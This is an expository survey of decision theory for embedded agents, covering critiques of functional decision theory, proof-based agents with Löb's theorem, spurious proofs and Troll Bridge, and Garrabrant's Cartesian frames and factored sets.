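MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about which function a machine computes. He imagines a foreign calculator whose output matches an ordinary one's, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If the sign means what it does here, the calculator works out the sum and reports its negative, but if the foreigners use the sign to mark positive numbers, it computes the same function as ours. MacAskill thinks nothing in the machine itself settles which description is right. The same would apply to the predictor's simulation, so whether FDT recommends one-boxing would depend on how we choose to interpret the simulation's symbols.

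The calculator example should not be much of a problem for a defender. On either reading, a different sum would have changed both displays, which is the test that Yudkowsky and Soares apply to the scribe. Likewise, a twin who writes "D" when she means to cooperate still counts as a twin. However, MacAskill expects the problem to arise for any account of subjunctive dependence, and he has a stronger argument for this. On most accounts of physical computation, a process computes a function if some mapping matches its physical states to the steps of the computation. There are many such mappings, so part of the American economy might happen to match the agent's decision function. Setting the function's output would then change the economy too.

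In a comment on MacAskill's critique, Demski says that FDT is an attempt to address problems that other theories share. EDT, for example, has trouble when the agent is a computer program that can prove too much about its own actions. He also thinks that much of the dispute doesn't require logical counterfactuals, because an updateless agent can do without them in a problem with one player and known probabilities. This approach works for transparent Newcomb once someone has specified how the prediction depends on the agent's rule, but it doesn't help an agent who has to work out for herself which parts of the world depend on that rule.

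### Supposing that a function has a different output

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that FDT requires the agent to suppose something logically impossible. If her decision function outputs "cooperate" for some input, there is no possible world where it outputs "defect" for the same input. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed their paper for a journal, writes in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) that he knows of no good model for such suppositions. He compares them with proofs by contradiction, in which mathematicians suppose something false and accept whatever follows from it. Everything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so if FDT recommended two-boxing, the second box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars.

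Schwarz also argues that the agent's probabilities would become incoherent. She presumably remains certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, which imply her function's true output, while supposing that the function outputs something else. He asks whether the function's outputs for other problems stay fixed under this supposition. If they don't, FDT may recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in some other problem.

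A graph avoids the first difficulty because an intervention changes only what lies downstream. An agent can set the output to "both boxes" and work out that the box is empty without drawing further conclusions from the contradiction. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the agent's hypotheticals as tools for comparing options, like notes on scratch paper, rather than as possible worlds. The consequences are determinate only because someone has already chosen the graph's arrows.

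They also argue that CDT has the same problem in a deterministic world, where the agent can perform only one act and must imagine performing others. The parallel is incomplete because a different act would contradict the actual past and laws of nature taken together, but would not be contradictory in itself.

Schwarz suggests that the agent instead suppose something possible, that she is the kind of agent who chooses this act. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar idea, in which the agent imagines using a different decision function. They reject it because she must also imagine that every predictor of her real function predicts the new one, so she still has to know which predictions to change.

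In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (2019), Chris Leong nonetheless defends a version of this approach. Wherever something depends on the agent's function, he would replace that function with a similar one that has the other output. In other cases he would have the agent forget some of what she knows. In transparent Newcomb, for example, she would forget her decision and the contents of the second box. Two consistent possibilities then remain: she takes only the second box and it is full, or she takes both and the second is empty. Comparing them does not require assuming anything mathematically false. Leong does not settle how similar the replacement function must be, and he calls for general techniques for deciding what to forget.

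### Choosing a known loss

MacAskill's best-known objection would apply even if someone supplied the graph. In his example, you must take one of two open boxes. The left box is free but contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death. The right box is empty and costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated you, predicted that you would take the right box, and therefore put the bomb in the left one. She left a note explaining this, and such predictions fail only once in a trillion trillion times. FDT recommends the left box, because if that were your function's output, there would almost certainly be no bomb. MacAskill thinks a theory of rational choice should never recommend the worse option to someone who knows exactly what each option will bring.

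Demski accepts the recommendation. He holds that anyone who poses such a problem should say how agents come to face it, and should judge decision rules by the probabilities before they do. Taking the left box saves a certain $100 at a tiny risk of burning, which is the better bet unless burning is as bad as losing 10²⁶ dollars. MacAskill objects that, by this standard, someone who used to prefer avocado sandwiches would have to order one even after learning that she likes hummus better. Demski replies that the best rule in advance is to order whichever you turn out to like.

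Another commenter points out that the answer depends on what the simulated agent sees. If it sees an empty left box, your response to a bomb does not affect the prediction, so an updateless agent who sees a bomb should pay the $100. MacAskill's case requires the simulated agent to see the bomb.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend choices of this kind with Derek Parfit's story of a hitchhiker dying in the desert. A driver will rescue her only if he predicts she will pay him $1,000 once they reach the city. Many people think she should pay on arrival, although paying gains her nothing by then. The problem has the same structure as transparent Newcomb, where most people would take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that intuitions about such cases depend too much on how one tells the story. This conclusion weakens the appeal to intuition against FDT, but it equally weakens the appeal to the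 hitchhiker in FDT's favour.

The main argument for FDT is that agents who follow it end up with more of what they want. Schwarz replies that this depends on how success is measured. Someone who already faces two full boxes, or who is being blackmailed for $1, does better by following CDT. He also describes a case in which having a child would make you miserable, but your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having the child, you would probably not exist. So if you value existing, FDT recommends having the child even though it will make you miserable.

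Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the dilemma at hand. They might exclude the father's case because his decision was not yours, but the same reason would exclude cases involving a twin. If running the same function makes the twin's decision yours, it makes the father's yours too.

Both critics think CDT can account for the advantages of being a cooperative person. MacAskill would use CDT to evaluate people's characters as well as their acts, so defecting can be the right act even though it is better to be someone who cooperates. Schwarz would build agents who follow CDT but care about others, since a twin who cares about her sister's prison sentence as much as her own will stay silent. His solution changes what the agents want, whereas in the original problem each agent cares only about herself.

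## Counterfactuals read off from proofs

Functional decision theory (FDT) needs someone to supply the arrows from the agent's decision function to whatever depends on it. In *proof-based decision theory*, which uses no graph, the agent has its own source code and that of its world, and proves theorems about the two programs to find out what depends on its choice.

### Searching for proofs

Newcomb's problem is easy to write as a program. In Vladimir Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), the world program U runs the agent's program A twice:

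1. Put $1,000 in the first box.
2. Run A. If it outputs "one box", put $1,000,000 in the second box. Otherwise leave the second box empty.
3. Run A again, and pay out whatever it takes.

The first run is the prediction and the second is the act. The agent looks for proofs of statements of the form "if A outputs a, then U pays u", and takes the act with the highest proven payoff. It usually works in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that is also strong enough to reason about programs and proofs. From the code of U alone, PA proves

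A = one box → U = $1,000,000

A = both boxes → U = $1,000

An agent that finds these two proofs and no misleading ones takes one box, even if nobody tells it that the predictor runs a copy of its program. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, similar proofs show that cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1, so the agent cooperates.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a version that chooses a whole decision rule. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and, for each one, checks whether PA proves that some rule leads to it. In their example, a researcher who has read the agent's source code can plant a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays him $100 million. He plants it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. The best outcome is to lose nothing. PA proves that refusing leads to this outcome but not that paying does, because the researcher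 blackmails agents who pay. The agent therefore refuses. Soares and Fallenstein consider it an advantage that the theorist doesn't have to locate the agent's copies, since any proof about the outcome must already take them into account.

The method requires a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program ever stops, and therefore whether a proof exists. Soares and Fallenstein accept this limit because they want to define the best choice, not build a working agent. A more serious limit is that the agent can evaluate a rule only if PA proves what the rule leads to. This is often impossible when outcomes are random or when other agents are searching for proofs about this agent.

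Foresight can also hurt the agent. In a game that Soares and Fallenstein take from Slepnev, a human and the agent each write down a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise both get nothing. The human, who knows only that the agent is an excellent predictor, writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1.

### The five-and-ten problem

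The arrow in these proofs stands for a *material conditional*, which is false only if its first part is true and its second part is false. It is therefore true whenever its first part is false. If an agent takes a $5 bill and leaves a $10 bill, the statement "if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing" is true as a material conditional.

*Embedded Agency* shows how this can ruin a very simple decision. The world program pays the agent whichever bill it takes. The agent spends a long time searching for a proof of a pair of conditionals,

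(A = 5 → U = x) and (A = 10 → U = y)

where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. It seems obvious that it will take the $10, but if the search is long enough, it takes the $5.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. *Löb's theorem* states that if PA can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then PA can prove P. With □ for "PA proves", this is

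□(□P → P) → □P

By Löb's theorem, PA proves "if P is provable, then P is true" only when it also proves P, although we might expect it to prove this for every P because we trust its proofs. The proof of the theorem assumes that PA proves this implication for some P, and uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P".

1. Suppose L is provable. Then PA proves "if L is provable, then P". By checking the proof of L, it also proves that L is provable. So it proves P.
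2. By the assumption, P is then true.
3. So if L is provable, P is true. This is equivalent to L, and PA can follow the argument, so it proves L.
4. Since L is provable, step 1 shows that PA proves P.

In the five-and-ten problem, let P be the pair "(A = 5 → U = 5) and (A = 10 → U = 0)".

1. Suppose PA proves P.
2. The agent finds the proof. Since 5 is greater than 0, it takes the $5.
3. The world pays $5, so the first conditional is true.
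4. The agent does not take the $10, so the second conditional has a false first part and is also true.
5. So if P is provable, P is true. PA can work this out from the two source codes.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

*Embedded Agency* calls this a *spurious proof*. Every step is valid, and the agent's choice makes the conclusion true. Further thought won't help, and since the agent never takes the $10, it never sees what would have happened. People can have equally strange thoughts about acts they know they won't perform. Someone about to take the $10 might think she would have to be blind to take the $5. This does no harm because the $5 is the worse option, whereas the agent's strange conclusion is about the $10, so it rejects the better one.

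We could try to avoid the problem by changing the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) identifies three properties that lead to Löb's theorem once a logic allows self-referential sentences: whatever is proved can be proved to be provable, PA or its equivalent can prove this about itself, and the consequences of provable statements are provable. Standard logics of knowledge and belief have the same properties. In a logic of knowledge, "if I know P, then P is true" holds for every P, so Löb's theorem makes every P provable and the logic inconsistent. The paper proposes two logics that avoid this result. But provability in PA has all three properties, so an agent that searches for proofs in PA needs another way to avoid the problem.

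### Limits on the search, and experiments

The agent above may seem designed to produce this result, since it takes the $5 when it finds a proof and the $10 otherwise. *Embedded Agency* also considers an agent that accepts any pair of conditionals and takes whichever bill has the higher payoff according to them. Its choice depends on which proof it finds first. If it starts with the shortest proofs, it takes the $10, because the genuine proof is very short. But a complicated world can make the genuine proof much longer without lengthening the spurious one.

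*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), which Slepnev wrote as cousin_it, describes an agent using Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT). Act 1 pays 5 and act 2 pays 10. A separate program gives the agent a proof, which the agent checks before acting on it. The program accepts only proofs that act 1 pays 5 and that anything else pays at most 5. If such a proof exists, the program finds it, the agent performs act 1, and the claim comes true, so by Löb's theorem the proof does exist. Vladimir Nesov, who developed these ideas with Slepnev, comments that a program like this could get the agent to do anything.

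Slepnev warns that this could happen by accident. Suppose the world program runs a long calculation before it returns the 10. A genuine proof about act 2 has to follow the calculation, but the spurious proof can skip it and be shorter. An agent that first looks at acts likely to have short proofs may then choose the worse act.

An earlier version of the proof-based agent searched only for proofs up to a fixed length. Slepnev objects that this limit is a "magic constant", because nothing in the world program determines what it should be.

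Making the agent slightly uncertain is often not enough either. *Embedded Agency* points out that an agent who is 95% sure of facing the five-and-ten problem can have the same trouble within that 95%. A better remedy is to make the agent occasionally take each action at random, in a way it can't predict. If it plays similar games often enough, it learns from experience that the $10 is worth more.

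But an agent that explores at random only learns what happens when it takes an act unpredictably. *Embedded Agency* describes such an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its source code and wants someone who wouldn't steal. A random theft may go unpunished, because the interviewer can't foresee it or treats it as a one-off, but a policy of stealing would lose the agent the job. Similarly, in Newcomb's problem, the agent would learn to take both boxes from random choices that the predictor can't foresee.

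### Acting against proofs about one's own choice

Nesov suggested a more direct repair. Before looking for payoffs, the agent checks whether PA proves that it won't take some act. If so, the agent takes that act at once. This is the *chicken rule*, also known as "playing chicken with the universe".

Slepnev uses the chicken rule to prove that his agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem. PA proves that one-boxing pays $1,000,000. Suppose PA also proved that one-boxing pays $42. The two payoffs contradict each other, so PA would prove that the agent doesn't take one box. The chicken rule would then make the agent take one box, and PA would have proved something false. So if PA proves only truths, the agent finds only the correct payoffs. The agent still has access to its full source code, but PA can no longer prove which act the agent will reject.

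In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) shows that some version of this rule is unavoidable for a simple class of agents. His agent has a halting oracle. For each act, the agent checks the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one that PA proves it will get if it takes the act. If PA proves that the agent won't take an act, then PA also proves every conditional about that act's payoff, so the agent records whichever payoff it checks first.

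Suppose the agent in the five-and-ten problem checks a payoff of $5 first for the $5 bill and a payoff of $0 first for the $10 bill. If PA proved that the agent won't take the $10 bill, the agent would record a payoff of $0 for the $10 bill and $5 for the $5 bill, and so it wouldn't take the $10 bill. By Löb's theorem, PA does prove that the agent won't take the $10 bill, and the agent takes the $5 bill.

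Benson-Tilsen proves that only one kind of search order guarantees the best act whatever the true payoffs are: for every act, the agent must start its search with a payoff at least as high as any it could get. Any act that the agent provably won't take then looks as good as possible to it, which has much the same effect as the chicken rule. Soares and Fallenstein's agent has this protection because its search starts with the best outcome.

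Benson-Tilsen still finds the rule unattractive, since the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. An agent able to edit its own code might not keep the rule. For an agent that uses probabilities, the obvious version of the rule is to take any act whose probability is zero, but in one framework this may only raise that probability to an infinitesimal.

The protection also doesn't extend to judging other programs. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always outputs "Low", in a world where High pays 3, Med pays 2 and Low pays 1. PA proves that the program never outputs "Med", so it also proves that if the program outputs "Med", the payoff is 3. A search for this program's best option may therefore settle on Med. Soares and Fallenstein ask how complex a program has to be to count as an agent, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count.

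### Counterfactuals ranked by proof length

Both "if I take the $10, I get $10" and "if I take the $10, I get nothing" may be provable, but the correct one may have the shorter proof. Scott Garrabrant informally conjectured that B is a genuine counterfactual consequence of A if PA can derive B from A with a much shorter proof than it needs to derive not-B from A. Comparing proof lengths would then separate genuine counterfactuals from spurious ones even when the agent's choice is already settled.

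Sam Eisenstat refuted the conjecture in *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals*. In his example, act 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and act 2 yields 5. The agent performs act 1 if PA proves that act 1 yields 10, and otherwise performs act 2.

Suppose the agent performs act 1. Then PA has proved that act 1 pays 10, and by following the program it can also prove that the agent performs act 1. So PA proves that the payoff is 10, and therefore that PA is consistent. Gödel showed that PA can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent, so PA is inconsistent and the payoff is 0.

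This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves that if the agent performs act 1, it gets 0. PA has no proof that act 1 yields 10, so the agent performs act 2. Yet mathematicians generally believe that PA is consistent, and if it is, the natural answer is that act 1 would have yielded 10. The conjecture still fails if the length of the agent's search is limited. Eisenstat shows that PA can then prove the right conditional by running the program and verifying that the agent doesn't perform act 1, but this proof is much longer than the proof of the wrong conditional.

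*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* proposed a modified conjecture based on a measure of distance between statements, but an update to the post reports a counterexample to this version too. *Counterfactual Induction* later built proof length into a variant of logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproven mathematical statements. This variant gives definite answers about impossible worlds, but it replaces ordinary probabilities with a more general kind of number. Definite answers may still be wrong, as Eisenstat's example shows for the original conjecture.

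### Troll Bridge

Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge* retells Eisenstat's result as a story. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge safely, 0 for not crossing, and −10 if a troll blows up the bridge. The troll does this if the agent crosses for a dumb reason. In the purely logical version, he does it if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. The agent takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove, and it is not easily misled by spurious proofs of the five-and-ten kind.

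Let P be "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

1. Suppose PA proves P, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. The agent can prove that not crossing pays 0. Since it crosses, it must also have proved that crossing pays 0 or 10.
3. PA has therefore proved two different payoffs for an act that the agent does perform, so PA is inconsistent.
4. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. So if P is provable, P is true. PA can follow this argument, so by Löb's theorem it proves P.

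The agent finds the proof and refuses to cross. Demski objects to its reason for refusing. The agent should be uncertain about what would happen, but it is sure that the bridge would blow up, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. He doesn't object to the refusal itself, since an agent that relies on proofs can't prove that its own logic is consistent.

An agent that uses probabilities makes a more obvious mistake. Suppose it assigns probability 1 to whatever it can prove, crosses if its probability of crossing is zero (the chicken rule), and otherwise chooses the act with the higher expected utility. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. If the agent can prove that crossing yields a utility of −10, it will never cross to maximize expected utility, so it can cross only because of the chicken rule, and the troll will then blow up the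 bridge. By Löb's theorem, the agent therefore proves that crossing yields −10. The same argument works if the explosion lowers utility by only 0.000001, so the agent gives up a gain of 10 to avoid a tiny loss that it should consider very unlikely.

Experience doesn't help much if the troll also punishes random exploration. Demski describes a learning agent based on logical induction that may cross safely many times, earning 10 each time, until it discovers the proof and stops. An agent that learns only from its rewards can keep crossing if it starts out optimistic enough. The problem mainly affects agents that reason logically about themselves.

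One commenter finds the reasoning sane, arguing that if such an agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is safe. It must then have proved its own consistency, which means it is inconsistent and shouldn't cross. Demski replies that a chess player considering a move shouldn't assume that only an insane player would make it and that her later moves will therefore be terrible. She can't tell whether the move is insane until she has worked out its consequences without that assumption.

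Demski compares Troll Bridge to the smoking lesion, where the agent also avoids an act because it would be a sign of an internal fault. He thinks proof-based decision theory resembles evidential decision theory (EDT) because the agent adds "I cross" to what it knows and checks what follows. The comparison is strongest for the probabilistic agent, since the cautious proof-based agent's refusal to cross could be explained by its inability to weigh risks.

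The argument in each of Demski's versions depends on the chicken rule or something like it. Without such a rule, the agent is vulnerable to the much more common spurious proofs. Demski considers the possibility that Troll Bridge is too hard and we should accept that agents will fail it.

### Two ways to avoid impossible suppositions

An agent runs into trouble when it asks what would happen if a fixed program gave a different output. One response is to deny that there is any fact about this and say that only one course of events takes place. On this view, the agent doesn't know its choice before acting, so it can work out which consequences follow from each act and compare them as material conditionals. Once it knows what it did, the conditionals about the other acts become trivially true, but they no longer matter because the decision is over.

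This account describes the proof-based agent, so it has the same problems with spurious proofs and Troll Bridge. It also makes the merits of a choice depend on the observer, because someone who has already worked out what the agent will choose can't use the same conditionals to judge the choice. A possible improvement is to replace material conditionals with conditional probabilities, treated as basic instead of defined as ratios. An agent could then have reasonable expectations about an act it gives probability zero, and it might avoid both the five-and-ten problem and Troll Bridge.

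The second proposal lets the source code vary with the agent's choice. Suppose a robot learns that its code is program A, takes the left path, and later confirms that A outputs "left". It wonders what would have happened if it had gone right. The same code can't produce two different decision rules, so if its rule had been different, its code would have been some other program, B, and it would have learned that instead. This counterfactual contains no contradiction. The proposal also needs no chicken rule, because a proof that program A goes left doesn't show what would happen if the robot were running B.

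A drawback is that the past has to change as well. If the robot's code had been B, its programmers must have written B, and something must have led them to do so. This chain of changes has to start somewhere, perhaps with different random events or different initial conditions, as in Dorr's account of counterfactuals in a deterministic world. An advantage is that changing the past implies that an agent should cooperate with a twin whose program comes from the same source code, because if the programmers had written something else, both would be running it.

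It is much less clear which alternative history the agent should imagine. Suppose it has faced the five-and-ten problem many times, and the left path has always led to the $10. To evaluate going right, it must imagine a version of itself that goes right despite this experience. The most plausible worlds containing such a program may be very unlike the agent's own. If going right pays $100 in some of them, the agent may decide to go right, against all its experience. A defender can answer that every approach has to imagine something odd here, and that an agent running some other program is less odd than a program built to maximise its winnings choosing the smaller bill. This answer shows that the imagined world is consistent, but not that its payoffs are relevant to the agent's decision.

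Like EDT, the proposal treats an agent's act as evidence of what kind of agent it is. Whether it solves Troll Bridge depends on how the agent imagines its code changing. For example, a troll could punish any program whose crossing results from a special exception in its code.

### A graph of inferences

Causal graphs avoid contradictions by cutting arrows, and Bunthut's *Towards a Formalisation of Logical Counterfactuals*, posted on the forum LessWrong, tries to do the same with proofs. The nodes of its graph are all the statements expressible in the language of a mathematical theory, and the edges are inferences. To suppose that a statement is false, the agent would change its truth value and work out what follows, much as in an intervention on a causal graph.

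Ordinary inferences don't fit easily into such a graph, because many of them combine several premises and a statement may have several proofs. There are also loops, so the result of a change could depend on the route one takes through the graph. Bunthut therefore uses a form of logic in which every inference turns one statement into an equivalent one, so the edges have no direction and a proof is a path through the graph.

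Changing a single statement is still not enough, because the theory could immediately prove the original statement again from its double negation. Bunthut changes a set of statements at once, chosen so that every proof of the conclusion uses at least one of them. Some of these statements keep their truth value and others become false. Bunthut also blocks the inferences that would restore the old values, then checks whether the theory can still prove the conclusion or its negation.

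Bunthut calls the method "not workable as is" because it starts from a set of changed statements, whereas an agent starts with a single supposition, such as "my program outputs 'defect'". Bunthut has no rule for finding the right set or deciding which statements in it should become false, and suspects that the supposition alone may not determine a unique answer, so the details of the decision problem might also be needed. One commenter suggests allowing edges that join several premises to a conclusion. Bunthut replies that an inference could then combine a premise affected by the change with one that isn't, making it unclear how to keep the two apart.

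## Cartesian frames, which describe choice without causal arrows

Functional decision theory (FDT) uses a graph to work out what each act would lead to, and a proof-based agent uses theorems. A *Cartesian frame* is a table that directly lists the world resulting from each combination of something the agent could do and something the environment could do. Scott Garrabrant introduced frames in 2020. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, he objects that the usual models of agents take the boundary between agent and environment as basic, with a simple and stable relation between inputs and outputs, and that they assume one particular way of dividing the world into variables.

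### Options, environments and worlds

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) defines a frame over a set W of possible worlds as a triple (A, E, ·). A is the set of the agent's options, and E is the set of possible states of the environment. The dot is a function that takes an option a and a state e and returns a world, a · e. A finite frame is a table with a row for each option, a column for each state and a world in each cell.

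Newcomb's problem is their first example, with the contents of the opaque box as the columns. If we describe each world by the agent's payoff, the frame is:

| | Box is full | Box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The same four worlds also fit into a different frame, in which the columns show whether the predictor is right:

| | Predictor is right | Predictor is wrong |
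|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Suppose each column has the same probability whichever row is chosen. In the first frame, taking both boxes is always worth $1,000 more than taking one, as causal decision theory (CDT) holds. In the second, if the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box is far better, as FDT holds. Both tables satisfy the definition of a frame, so the definition gives no reason to prefer either theory.

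### Controlling and observing events

Garrabrant (2020), in a talk also titled *Cartesian Frames*, uses frames to define counterparts of an agent's outputs and inputs. He treats an event S as a set of possible worlds, such as all worlds where it rains.

- The agent can *ensure* S if some row lies entirely inside S.
- She can *prevent* S if some row lies entirely outside S.
- She can *control* S if she can both ensure and prevent it.
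- She can *observe* S if, for any two options a₀ and a₁, she has an option that leads to the same world as a₀ whenever S occurs and the same world as a₁ whenever it doesn't.

His example is an agent who may carry an umbrella:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Carry an umbrella | Umbrella, rain | Umbrella, sun |
| Carry none | No umbrella, rain | No umbrella, sun |

She controls whether she has an umbrella. She can't observe whether it is raining, because she has no option of carrying an umbrella only when it rains. If she knows the weather before she decides, the frame has two more rows, "carry an umbrella only if it rains" and "carry one only if it is sunny". She can then observe whether it is raining, because for any two rows there is a row that matches the first when it rains and the second when it is sunny. She also controls more events, such as whether she has the right equipment for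 the weather.

We can treat carrying an umbrella as a basic act and carrying one only in the rain as a plan built from it. We can also treat matching the weather and failing to match it as the basic acts, which makes "always carry an umbrella" the more complicated plan. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* gives neither description priority.

In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant explains that observing an event here means being able to base a choice on it. The definitions therefore have some odd consequences. A powerless agent, who has only one option, can observe every event, because a₀ and a₁ are then the same option and she can trivially copy both. If the frame has only one column, the agent alone determines which world results, but she can observe only events that are certain or impossible.

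Another example adds a column to the umbrella table for the case where a meteor strikes before the agent is born. Every row now contains the meteor world, so she can't prevent any event that includes it or ensure any event that excludes it. She therefore controls nothing, although she can still ensure that either she carries an umbrella or the meteor strikes. If we assume no meteor strikes, we can delete the column, and she regains control over whether she carries an umbrella.

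### Why no event is both controllable and observable

As long as the frame has at least one column, Garrabrant shows that the agent can't both control and observe the same event. The proof is short:

1. Suppose she can control and observe S. Pick any column.
2. She can prevent S, so some option a₀ leads to a world outside S in this column. She can also ensure S, so some option a₁ leads to a world inside S.
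3. Since she can observe S, she has an option a that copies a₀ if S occurs and a₁ if it doesn't.
4. If a leads to a world inside S in this column, it must be the world that a₀ leads to, which is outside S. If a leads to a world outside S, it must be the world that a₁ leads to, which is inside S. Both are impossible.

The option a has the same fault as the contrary agent who does the opposite of what the predictor forecasts. The proof requires the frame to have at least one column because, without any, every claim about all columns is trivially true. An agent with at least one option could then both control and observe every event.

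The contradiction arises whenever one option leads to S and another doesn't in the same column. So if the agent can observe S, every column must lie entirely inside S or entirely outside it, and her choice doesn't affect whether S occurs. This condition is necessary but not sufficient. In the first umbrella table, the agent doesn't affect the weather but still can't observe it.

### The transparent boxes

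In transparent Newcomb, the predictor forecasts only what the agent would do if it saw that the second box was full. We can model this as a frame whose rows are the agent's four decision rules and whose columns show whether the prediction is right. Each cell gives the contents of the second box and what the agent takes.

| Decision rule | Predictor is right | Predictor is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One box if full, both if empty | Full, takes one | Empty, takes both |
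| Always one box | Full, takes one | Empty, takes one |
| Always both boxes | Empty, takes both | Full, takes both |
| Both boxes if full, one if empty | Empty, takes one | Full, takes both |

Each column contains worlds where the box is full and worlds where it is empty, so the agent can't observe, in Garrabrant's sense, whether the box is full. She can see the box's contents, and her decision rule can respond to them, but the rule also affects whether the box is full.

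To observe whether the box is full, the agent would need an option that leads to the same world as "always both boxes" if it is full and the same world as "always one box" if it is empty. The rule in the last row copies these acts but doesn't always lead to the same worlds. When the predictor is right, the rule leaves her with an empty box, whereas always taking one box would have given her a full one. If the predictor is infallible, we can delete the second column, and the agent then controls whether the box is full.

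This result supports updateless reasoning, because an agent who conditions on seeing a full box treats its contents as settled even though her decision rule affects them. Garrabrant's later definition of observation, which uses independence, leads to the same result. However, a causal theorist can draw a different frame, with the same four rules as rows and "full" and "empty" as columns. The contents then never depend on the row, and every combination of responses has a row, so the agent does observe the box. Both frames have the same options and worlds. The theory of frames shows what follows from each, but it doesn't determine which one correctly describes the agent's situation.

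### Subagents

*Embedded Agency* left open whether Emmy should decide as though she also controlled another robot with the same code. Frames let a theorist draw the agent's boundary around one robot or both and compare the results. Suppose each robot can cooperate or defect. If we treat them as a team, the frame has four rows, one for each combination of acts, and a single column. If we treat only one robot as the agent, the other's choice becomes part of the environment, and the frame is the usual two-by-two table.

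Garrabrant and colleagues call the single robot a *multiplicative subagent* of the team, because the team's options are combinations of its members' options. An *additive subagent* faces the same environment as the larger agent but has fewer options, usually because it has made a commitment. In their example, a driver can take a seaside road, a highway or a country road. If she commits to avoiding the country road, she becomes an additive subagent of her earlier self. Similarly, an agent in transparent Newcomb who commits to leaving the $1,000 behind if the box is full keeps only the first two rows of the table above.

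More generally, a subagent plays a game whose outcomes are the larger agent's options. For example, what a sales department does depends on what one employee and her colleagues choose. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every subagent combines the two types. The larger agent first commits to a subset of its options, and the subagent is then one member of a team that chooses among them.

These definitions help locate the disagreement over the twin prisoner's dilemma. A causal theorist treats each twin as a multiplicative subagent of the pair, with the other twin in the environment. A defender of FDT would instead delete the two rows in which the twins act differently, because two copies of a deterministic program can't do that. This leaves an additive subagent of the pair, with the options "both cooperate" and "both defect". Each twin's choice then determines what both do, so there is no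 separate choice to move into the environment.

### Levels of description

Frames don't require a fixed list of variables, because any set of worlds counts as an event, so a theorist can change the level of description without redrawing a graph. Garrabrant and colleagues describe an agent who may or may not ask for chocolate. The environment has four possible states, because the available fruit is either apples or oranges and there may or may not be chocolate. The agent's enjoyment is 3 if she gets chocolate and 2 if she gets fruit. When the cells give only her enjoyment, each apple column becomes identical to the corresponding orange column. Garrabrant and colleagues treat frames that differ only in duplicate rows or columns as equivalent, so the four columns reduce to two.

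Exact relations between variables cause trouble for causal graphs but not for Cartesian frames, in which the mean of a list of numbers is just a coarser description of the list. However, the level of description can affect what an agent counts as observing. If the worlds in the first umbrella table recorded only the weather, both rows would be the same. The agent would in effect have one option, so she would count as observing the rain, although she has learned nothing new about it.

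### Probability, choice and time

Frames have no probabilities and no rule for choosing between rows. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* presents them as a theory of what an agent could do, leaving aside what she does or should do. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest adding probabilities for the columns, which would let us say that an agent maximises expected utility. This would not settle the dispute over Newcomb's problem, because the calculations above show that the recommendation also depends on the choice of columns.

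Frames also assume that the agent can freely choose any row. A deterministic program in a deterministic world will only choose one, so something else has to determine what the other rows contain. In the five-and-ten problem, the frame has one column and two rows, which pay $5 and $10. No spurious proof can mislead an agent that is given this table, because the theorist has already filled in the correct payoffs. An agent that has to work out the table from its own source code still needs a theory of counterfactuals.

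Garrabrant also hoped to derive time from frames. Since an agent can't control what she observes, we can naturally think of the events she observes as earlier than those she controls. To see how this might work in chess, suppose each row is a complete plan for White. White can't observe Black's first move in this frame, because her own first move can't depend on it. If we make White's first move part of the environment, the agent that remains can observe Black's first move. Transferring White's later moves to the environment one at a time gives a series of frames in which she controls less and observes more.

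Garrabrant later concluded that frames mostly fail to capture a meaningful notion of time. In the 2021 interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, he told Filan he was dissatisfied because frames take as given the function from options and environments to worlds, which he thought should be derived. Taking that function as given means assuming that the agent's part and the environment's part can vary independently. Trying to explain that independence in more basic terms led him to factored sets.

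## Factored sets as a replacement for the graph

Causal graphs start from a list of variables that someone has already chosen. Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, argues that much of what researchers infer about causes from data depends on this choice. A doctor who misidentifies a symptom, for example, may reason carefully about the wrong variables. Garrabrant proposes starting with only a set of possible worlds and their probabilities, and treating every way of sorting the worlds into groups as a possible variable. Many of these variables are exact functions of one another, and causal graphs stop matching the probabilities in such cases.

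The *factored set* is an alternative to the causal graph that describes each world as a combination of values of independent factors. It has no arrows. The factors that each variable depends on determine which variables are independent and which come first.

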